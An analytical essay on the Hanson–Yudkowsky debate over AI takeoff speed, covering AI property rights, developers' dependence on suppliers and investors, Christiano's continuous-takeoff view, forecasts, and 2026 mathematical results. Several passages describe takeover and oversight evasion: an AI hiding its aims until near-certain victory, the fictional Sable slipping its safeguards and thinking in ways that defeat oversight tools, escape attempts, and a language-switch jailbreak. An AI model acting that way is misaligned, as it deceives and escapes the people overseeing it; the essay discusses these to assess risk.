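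Guive Assadi makes a similar argument at greater length in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could easily take it by force. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He wants AIs to have property rights so that they have the same reason to protect the system.

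Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose rights for AIs to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Many small, repeated trades would then make peace the better strategy for both sides. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi explains that their proposal relies on AIs still wanting to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. His own argument is meant to work even when human labour is worthless.

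Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI can do everything by itself, if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they can agree on a rule that only AIs may own property. He gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5–10% chance. His argument assumes that many AIs arrive gradually, so it cannot be evidence against a foom.

The possibility of a rule that excludes humans is a serious problem for Hanson too. Retirees can vote, many have working children, and every worker expects to grow old, but no AI expects to become human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the calculation that taking someone's property is worthwhile if the property is worth more than the cost of the theft plus whatever its owner would have produced with it. Others' fear of being next adds to that cost, but perhaps not by enough to prevent the theft. American settlers took most of the Native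 Americans' land while respecting one another's deeds. American property law survived even though, as Assadi points out, breaking treaties with the Cherokees made other tribes harder to negotiate with and worsened the Indian Wars.

### What developers depended on in 2026

No AI developer was close to self-sufficient in 2026. Many bought chips from Nvidia, which relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its designs, and TSMC relied on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. AI supply agreements and orders took about half of the available memory-chip capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Epoch AI estimated in September that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, needed 946 megawatts of electricity,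 about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

Developers also depended on outside funding. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The company spent about two dollars for every dollar it received from customers, so it could not have continued for long without investors.

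Governments could also act against developers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that an appeals court had upheld the designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

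This dispute only partly supports Hanson's view. It shows that a government can punish a leading developer, but the government punished Anthropic for wanting to limit the government's use of a model, not for becoming too powerful. The designation also did not stop Anthropic from having the highest-scoring model in November. Governments may also prefer to take control of a leader rather than restrain it, as Shulman expected. Suppliers and investors have a similar conflict of interest, because they profit from the leader's growth and might act against the leader only once they see it as a threat.

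### How automation could weaken these ties

A developer will need fewer outside experts once its models can do most of the research. A software intelligence explosion would not need new chips, so chipmakers could not stop one by refusing to sell more. An electricity supplier or a government could still cut the power, but only if it realised in time what was happening.

Dependence on chipmakers should last longer. Even with excellent robots, a developer would have to build factories and obtain machines, chemicals and ores that now come from many countries. Hanson distinguishes automated production from local production. If thousands of firms automated their own factories, a leader would still have to trade with them. That need to trade could restrain the leader without giving ordinary people any bargaining power, unless they owned shares in those firms or could tax them.

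Having customers already makes AI companies quite different from UberTool, which planned to keep its improvements to itself. Hanson expected the first project with cheap emulations to sell them despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible, and AI companies have behaved similarly. Selling access to their models lets other firms share in the gains and gives rivals a chance to learn from the models' outputs, though the companies still keep many of their methods secret.

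Shulman described a more secretive way to make money. Emulations could create music, games and books for sale online without buyers knowing who had made them. An AI developer could likewise sell finished software or drug designs and keep the model that produced them private, so that rivals could not use it.

Over time, developers may also have less reason to sell access. A chip that serves customers can't be used for research, so selling makes sense only while the revenue buys more progress than the chip would produce directly. If automated researchers became valuable enough, a developer might do better to keep them all for itself, provided it had enough money or investors willing to wait. OpenAI could hardly have afforded this in 2026, when it was losing more than $10 billion a quarter even with revenue from customers.

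## Can takeoff be continuous and still fast?

Suppliers, customers and governments can restrain a leading developer only if they have time to act. How much warning they would get became a central question in the later debate, when Paul Christiano took Hanson's side without relying on emulations or growth modes. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) compared a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy, and thought the acceleration more likely.

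### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year. The world economy now takes roughly 25 years to double, which is a little under 3% a year, so even the early stage of a slow takeoff would be almost seven times as fast. That stage could also be brief. If growth rose from 3% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% in successive years (invented figures), output would double over those four years, and it could double again in the fifth.

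Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. He thought the slightly worse AI would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. The most capable system would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, and its builders would have no overwhelming advantage. He thought the argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

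Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it, so research would speed up gradually. He accepted that this would eventually lead to runaway growth. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the years before that, and still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

### Why output might give no warning

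In a conversation with Christiano published in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, their uranium pile was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might similarly have far less than 95% of the final system's ability.

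Yudkowsky also pointed to thresholds in the world around the AI. An AI that can hide 95% of its intentions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that can hide all of them is free to act. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. He expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back weaker systems, and thought that a system able to get around these obstacles could also take over. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend, growing at perhaps 5% a year, until the world abruptly ended.

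Scott Alexander's summary of the exchange, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates how continuous progress can still have abrupt effects. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. He compares this to the number of neurons in primates, which roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, though only the second increase led to spaceflight.

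These examples show that a slightly worse version can have a much smaller effect, but not that AI behaves like a nuclear pile. Companies have earned tens of billions of dollars from AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence, as Christiano would have predicted, while nobody would have paid for electricity from a pile that was almost critical. Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test in advance, because he expects ordinary economic growth until takeoff.

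Growth in world output could give little warning of a fast takeoff even if AI develops continuously. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Suppose this growth continues after AI revenue reaches 1% of world output, all of the revenue is additional output, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. World output would then grow by 6%, 15%, 45% and 122% in the four years after AI revenue reaches that share.

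In the four years before the 122% year, output would have risen by only 84%. Christiano's definition would therefore class this as a fast takeoff, even though AI revenue grew by the same percentage every year. If AI revenue only tripled each year, the takeoff would count as slow. The calculation is crude, since AI revenue partly replaces other spending and customers would probably adopt AI more slowly as it spread. But a quantity that grows smoothly and very fast can have little effect on the total until a year or two before it makes up most of it.

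### How often technology jumps

Christiano's historical claim is easier to check than his forecast. AI Impacts, a research group, searched 37 technological trends for discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. It reported in 2020 that ten events had each clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

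AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its rate of ten cases in 37 trends can't be generalized to all technologies. Most have probably never had a jump that large. Some of the ten, such as the height of the first Egyptian pyramid, also had little effect on anything else. The study therefore supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, but it also shows that they happen too often to rule out.

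In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a prediction they disagreed about, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard. Each solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, which is usually the hardest.

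Yudkowsky did slightly better than Christiano, having given the outcome about twice the probability. Someone who had considered the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Neither had thought a gold medal likely. The result is better evidence about speed than about jumps, since AI could have reached that standard through four years of rapid but steady improvement.

### What a three-month lead is worth

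Continuous progress tends to keep a takeoff broad, because the project in second place is only slightly behind. But if progress is fast enough, "slightly behind" in time can mean far behind in ability. Suppose a leader and a rival follow the same exponential path, with the rival L months behind, and that capability doubles every D months. The leader is then more capable than the rival by a factor of

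2^(L/D)

The table applies this to a three-month lead, which is roughly the recent gap between the top companies. The last column shows the lead one developer would need to match ten equally placed rivals combined.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed to match ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.04 times | 13 years |
| 1 year | 1.19 times | 3.3 years |
| 9 months | 1.26 times | 2.5 years |
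| 1 month | 8 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times | 23 days |

A three-month lead is worth very little at either of Christiano's threshold doubling times, four years and one year. The same is true at nine months, about the recent doubling time for sales of AI computing power. Such a lead becomes decisive only when doubling times fall to a month or less.

This is awkward for Hanson, who expected the whole economy to double every week to month after the transition. He had good reason to think such growth could be broad, because thousands of firms would share in it. But if AI developers were still three months apart then, the leader would be between 8 and 8,000 times as capable as its nearest rival. Hanson's scenario therefore requires the time between developers to shrink as growth speeds up.

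The formula assumes that the rival does not catch up in the meantime. If leads shrank in proportion to doubling times, the leader's advantage would never change. For example, a ten-day lead with a 30-day doubling time would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.26, the same as a three-month lead does now. Whether the advantage grows therefore depends on whether innovations would leak faster when AI does the research.

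Some kinds of leakage would probably not speed up much. Hiring a rival's staff takes months, and a follower that has learned the leader's method must still train its own model. Theft could be much quicker. Lifland and colleagues warned in November that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's parameters. A thief with the parameters would skip training but still need enough chips to run the model.

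A rival's own AI researchers would also speed up its work, though always later than the leader's did. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, as in a software explosion with a returns parameter above 1, a lead that stays constant in time becomes a larger gap in capability every month, even if the leader does nothing to hold its rivals back.

Getting far ahead of one rival is also easier than overtaking the rest of the world. A developer that started with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity would need about ten doublings to equal the rest, even if no one else grew. That would take seven and a half years if its capacity doubled every nine months, or ten weeks if it doubled every week. Software alone might not be enough, because much of the world's capacity consists of factories, land and people.

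### Forecasts of how long takeoff will take

Whether doubling times could get that short depends on what happens as AI takes over research. Tom Davidson modeled this transition in detail in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. He then estimated how much more "effective compute" AI would need to get from the first point to the second. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms that use it.

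Progress in Davidson's model is continuous. Developers spend more on chips and find better algorithms, and AI automates a growing share of the algorithm research. Even so, he estimated about a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years and about a 10% chance that it would last less than three months. The model originally predicted full automation around 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the figures moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

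In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story of a faster takeoff, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that quantitative measures had advanced about 65% as fast as it predicted. At that pace, takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August.

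The scenario also placed the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the actual gap between the top American companies to be two months at most. The scenario therefore overstated the lead, as Hanson would have expected.

The AI Futures Project's later model divides the process into three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researchers, it can take over AI research entirely, and the last stage begins. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers acquire more computing power.

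Lifland adjusted the model's results for factors it left out, such as AI's effect on chip production. His odds are surprisingly close to Davidson's, considering that the two measured different intervals:

| Forecast | Interval | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings, 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence | 26% | 43% |
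| Lifland's adjusted view, 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

The forecasters were much less consistent about when takeoff would start. Between April and December 2025, their median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because they had improved the model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI improved at coding faster than they had expected. By August, his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

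In November they changed their minds again, largely because METR's findings at Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and all of them now thought an AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

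When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date for such an AI was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, and simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One uncertain estimate for one company caused most of this revision. The forecast dates deserve little trust because they moved by years within months, but the forecasters have consistently treated a takeoff of about a year as a serious possibility.

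METR's estimate also illustrates how gradual progress can hide a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for its models to improve twice as fast. Part of the improvement comes from more computing power, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' work contribute equally to finding those methods, the work would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

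Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. She considered this figure very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported from the company's internal models. If she is even roughly right, AI can make researchers many times faster while outsiders see models improve only twice as fast.

### The mathematical results of 2026

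In 2026, mathematics was a good test of whether steady progress can have sudden effects. Three years earlier, leading models had struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says they still found high-school mathematics challenging in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems designed for top human experts and had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI expected them to solve more problems that no human had solved.

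The pace then increased abruptly. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and in July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. The previous record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. This is a jump of more than three decades by AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities.

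Steady growth in ability can produce a change this sharp, because nearly every problem can stay too hard for a long time before many become solvable at about the same time. Suppose the difficulty of 1,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability rises by one standard deviation a year, starting three standard deviations below the average difficulty. AI could solve 1 problem at the start, 23 after a year, 159 after two years and 500 after three.

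Real progress was less smooth than in this example, because the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. The way companies published their results also made the change look more sudden. OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems on a single day, 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved 63% of the 372, and estimates that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a company can attempt thousands of problems at once, which no group of mathematicians could do.

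Progress remained fast after that. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in early September a large team of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check. By 9 November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast.

These results fit Yudkowsky's account of thresholds better than Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect. The systems that won gold medals in 2025 contributed very little to research mathematics, but their successors transformed the field within about a year. A forecast based on AI's contributions up to then would have badly underestimated this change.

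Christiano was right that weaker versions come first, sometimes from a different developer. The Riemann hypothesis is about a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Certain zeros of this function all lie in a strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. In October, OpenAI's model gave the first proof that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

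The sudden change in mathematics was not local, since OpenAI and Anthropic produced major results within a few months of each other. Neither needed an AI that had improved itself in isolation. Crossing a threshold gives one developer a large advantage only if its rivals take a long time to follow.

The wider world has also changed much less than mathematics. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, although he expected some of the ideas to be useful once people understood them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a similar gap in computer security, where the number of known software flaws has grown significantly faster than the number that attackers are known to have exploited. Yudkowsky's point about vaccines applies here, since a discovery may change little until someone puts it to use.

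Mathematics is unusually well suited to sudden progress, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build a laboratory, recruit patients or obtain a licence. AI research shares only some of these advantages, because even experiments scored by a computer require scarce chips.

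## How have Hanson and Yudkowsky revised their positions?

Hanson and Yudkowsky have changed their arguments more than their main conclusions. Hanson still thinks a local takeoff is very unlikely, and Yudkowsky still thinks an AI far above human level would probably be fatal. But Hanson came to rely heavily on how far away human-level AI seemed to be, and Yudkowsky came to rely less on AI self-improvement.

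### Hanson before ChatGPT

In February 2013 Hanson granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind on purpose would be new, and that this ability might help it improve itself. But he wrote that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, with only three large, lasting increases in the growth rate, so he thought one more factor was unlikely to produce a foom. He wanted the study of economic growth to guide thinking about AI "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

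That condition may now be starting to apply. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, measurements of AI research should begin to count for more than the history of farming, even by Hanson's own rule.

Hanson's 2014 reply to Bostrom relied on the view that intelligence is an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them, and that this ability requires thousands of good modules. To be much better than the world at innovation, a project would need better versions of most of these modules, which he thought was too much for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets. He compared expecting this of one project to someone in the year 1000, who knew that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal, picturing a single blacksmith forging an industry.

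Hanson added that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. Google introduced the Transformer three years later. Hanson did concede that emulations might bring an abrupt gain, because an emulation that almost works isn't much use. Yudkowsky has made the same argument about AI in general.

By September 2019 Hanson was arguing mainly about timing. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that it was too early to put much effort into its risks. He compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

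Hanson's reasoning depended on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it arrives in a single step that could come at any time, the chance is 0.5% every year, which Hanson accepted was high enough to justify acting early. If it instead takes many small steps, and researchers needed decades to complete the first half, they will almost certainly not finish in the next five years.

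Hanson thought the second case was much closer to the truth. His most concrete evidence was that citations of academic papers follow a similar pattern in every field, and the most-cited papers receive only a small share of the total. He agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

Citations are a poor guide here because they measure how often researchers mention a paper, not how much it improves a system. Gundlach and colleagues measured performance instead, and attributed almost three-quarters of the progress they could explain to the Transformer alone.

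The estimate of a century was weak for a different reason. Hanson based it on AI researchers' judgements, in 2012 or earlier, of how far their own fields had come. Those researchers may well have been right about the methods they were using. But developers later made most of their progress by training large networks on text, and nobody could have predicted how fast this would advance by asking people who worked on other methods.

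Hanson also told AI Impacts that a foom would be a perfectly good reason to start work early, since nobody could do much once it began. But he said many people who worried about AI had since distanced themselves from that scenario, and he had not heard many other reasons to act so far ahead.

### Hanson since 2023

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the argument a much larger audience. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists seven conversations and debates about AI risk dated 3 to 12 May 2023, including ones with Mowshowitz, Katja Grace and Scott Aaronson.

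Hanson restated his position that year, calling Yudkowsky's scenario logically possible but "crazy far" from past experience. He wrote that in earlier transitions large parts of the world had grown together, and no tiny part had suddenly exterminated the rest. That description fits the rise of industry better than the arrival of modern humans, who almost completely replaced the other human species.

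He also put more weight on the claim that a dangerous AI would need its own plans and goals. He regarded the chatbots of the time as tools and thought they looked especially unlike the systems people feared. That contrast has held up poorly, because developers now sell agents that carry out whole projects. However, a system that plans how to do what a customer asked for is still different from one with hidden aims of its own.

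A very large AI would also have to solve enormous problems of internal coordination. In a podcast with the writer Richard Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), Hanson described firms as existing superintelligences that improve only slowly. The comparison partly fits a company running millions of AI agents, since the agents might duplicate work or misunderstand one another as employees do. It fits a single model less well, because training adjusts every part of a network towards the same objective, which managers cannot do with their employees' brains.

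Hanson now also stressed that caution could do harm. He doubted that slowing AI down would only delay its benefits, because fear of nuclear disasters had led to rules that for 70 years prevented most of what nuclear power could have done. He also thought a decade-long transition would give developers plenty of time to notice problems through ordinary testing.

Even so, Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually and to be quite unlike us, as Hanania notes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Hanson sees this partly as a new form of an old problem. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing worries about AI with fears of admitting too many immigrants, or of letting the young question too many traditions.

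In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk of AI catastrophe, Hanson said that AI could take another hundred years to match people generally. He based this on how slowly machines have been taking over people's jobs. He still thought that some innovation might cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to about two months.

Tracking jobs is a sensible way to judge when AI will transform the economy, but jobs are a late indicator of what AI can do, as the gap between freelance test scores and productivity figures in 2026 shows. Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of problem AI can solve and how well it solves them.

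Shapira also found a difficulty in Hanson's account of growth, which held that spreading innovations matters even more than making them. Shapira replied that an innovation can spread inside one large AI in less than a millisecond. If spreading is the slow part of human progress, an AI that does it almost instantly should progress much faster than people do. Hanson could answer that an innovation can also spread quickly to other projects, which is what matters for locality, but a developer can let innovations spread within its own AI while trying to keep them from other projects.

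Hanson conceded little after 2008 beyond the novelty of self-redesign and the size of AlphaGo's advance. He kept his theory of growth modes and his view that intelligence consists of many specific tools. He published a book about emulations, *The Age of Em*, in 2016, but the arguments he made in 2019 and 2023 don't depend on emulations coming first. He also stopped presenting Cyc as a model for AI.

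### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2021

Yudkowsky made his clearest concession in September 2021, in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on AI risk. He wrote that during the 2010s, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson.

He did not find this reassuring, because he thought it showed that events can be more extreme than what a forecaster can confidently defend. That is a fair lesson from how soon the abilities arrived. But he had also underestimated the computing power they would take, which should make him less worried about a small, unnoticed project.

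In the same comments, Yudkowsky said he was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own code and the ability to test modified copies of itself, would become superintelligent. He was much less sure how far below that level the process could start. He also thought developers might get large gains just by making training runs bigger, before any AI was improving itself. Self-improvement therefore no longer had to account for the whole rise from weak AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI.

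He also described a takeover in which people would notice nothing unusual until the last few seconds. A sufficiently capable AI would conceal its aims, wait while its chance of winning rose from 90% to 99.9999%, and then kill everyone at once. If this is right, the absence of a visible foom is little comfort, but critics also have very little they could observe that would count against him.

Later that year, in an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that events since his debate with Hanson had supported him more than Hanson. His main reason was that people with Hanson's outlook seemed surprised by AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, judging by their earlier writing. He said that somebody can always find a measure afterwards on which progress was smooth.

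Christiano replied that, if so, Yudkowsky should be able to win bets about which trends would break, and he offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky answered that they cared about different things. He was much more interested in what AI would suddenly be able to do than in how much money it would make.

### Does the 2025 book need a foom?

Yudkowsky then became more pessimistic in public. In April 2022 he announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

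Clara Collier wrote in her review, *More Was Possible*, that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction. She found this remarkable because MIRI's earlier case had depended on a single AI improving itself uncontrollably. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected its values to change beyond recognition as it improved itself. He and Soares now emphasise that developers train AI without being able to specify its values directly. Collier observed that the conclusion had stayed the same despite the change in reasoning.

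In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), the alignment researcher Max Harms defended the book. He thought one of its most useful lessons was that the danger does not depend on a foom. In the book's fictional scenario, a company lets a new AI called Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable finds a way around its safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much until after it had disempowered humanity. Harms added that several AIs might take off side by side, which the book also allows for.

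Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. She disagreed, but in a reply to Harms she accepted that she should have distinguished more carefully between a foom and other kinds of sudden change. She still thought the story needed a radical break between Sable and earlier systems, because otherwise developers could learn to control Sable by studying its predecessors.

The replies to that comment show how hard it is to say what counts as a break. One defender said that Sable differs from earlier models by about three technical advances, such as reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words, and that this is roughly the difference between one GPT generation and the next. Another reader accepted that Sable's builders had given it this way of reasoning, but pointed out that Sable then develops a new mode of thinking, which makes it more capable and defeats the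 tools for overseeing it. The reader thought much the same could happen to a model that thinks only in English, for example if it began to use sarcasm that a humourless overseer missed.

Yudkowsky and Soares have evidence that safeguards can fail when circumstances change. Developers trained early chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting around this training by asking in Portuguese. A more capable AI might similarly get around its safeguards by thinking in terms its developers had not anticipated. But developers also found and fixed many such failures, and Collier was right that these examples make failure plausible but not certain.

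Harms agreed with her on that point. He thought the book did not prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and hoped it would persuade people that the danger was serious enough to act on. But he defended the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. He compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where people can practise on other problems first but cannot try again if they fail.

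The case for danger therefore requires only that people can no longer stop one or more AIs, and that safety methods that work on weaker systems fail on those AIs. It does not require a local takeoff. Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in 2008, when he said that AIs might advance together and then leave humans out. Hanson answers it in his later arguments about law and property, but not in his four objections, which mostly concern whether one project can get far ahead of the others.

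This is also the reason for acting early that Hanson said in 2019 he had rarely heard. He might accept the logic but reject the premise, because he expects people to see clear signs of a problem while they can still fix it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. They expect AIs to try to escape a little more competently each time, and people to see each attempt as nothing new.

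That second point is stronger because it does not require anything sudden. But it is a claim about how people respond to gradual warnings, and it depends on politics at least as much as on AI. Kraus lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of the questions the book leaves unsettled.

### Who do outsiders think did better?

When MIRI published the debate as a book, a blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places. The blogger was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all, and preferred to learn about the world by observation rather than imagination. That preference was reasonable in 2013, when there was little to observe, but it is no longer a reason to dismiss the subject.

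After debating Hanson, Shapira sided with Yudkowsky. He wrote that someone in 1970 could plausibly have argued that people play chess well because of their accumulated culture of books and shared lessons, yet AlphaZero surpassed human players starting from only the rules. But chess, like Go, is unusually well suited to self-play, and language models did need to learn from human writing.

Collier judged Yudkowsky more harshly. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and Collier pointed out that it had already spent plenty of time there. By November 2026, AI had gone from struggling with arithmetic to helping Levent Alpöge of Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis in about three years. That is much longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky specified in 2008. It is also very hard to reconcile with Hanson's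 2024 suggestion that AI might need another century to match people generally, even though mathematics is only one field.

One reader of Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano rejected the whole exercise because vague predictions leave too much room for interpretation, and wanted numerical forecasts that could be scored. The 2008 debate contains one suitable pair of numbers. Hanson put the chance of a sudden, local takeover below 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

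Even these estimates would do little to settle who was right. If Hanson's was exactly 1% and Yudkowsky's exactly 10%, and a foom never happens, Hanson will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and Yudkowsky 90%, so the result will favour Hanson by only 1.1 to 1. If Yudkowsky's real estimate was 50%, it will favour Hanson by about 2 to 1. A foom might leave nobody alive to compare the forecasts, but it would favour Yudkowsky by at least 10 to 1.
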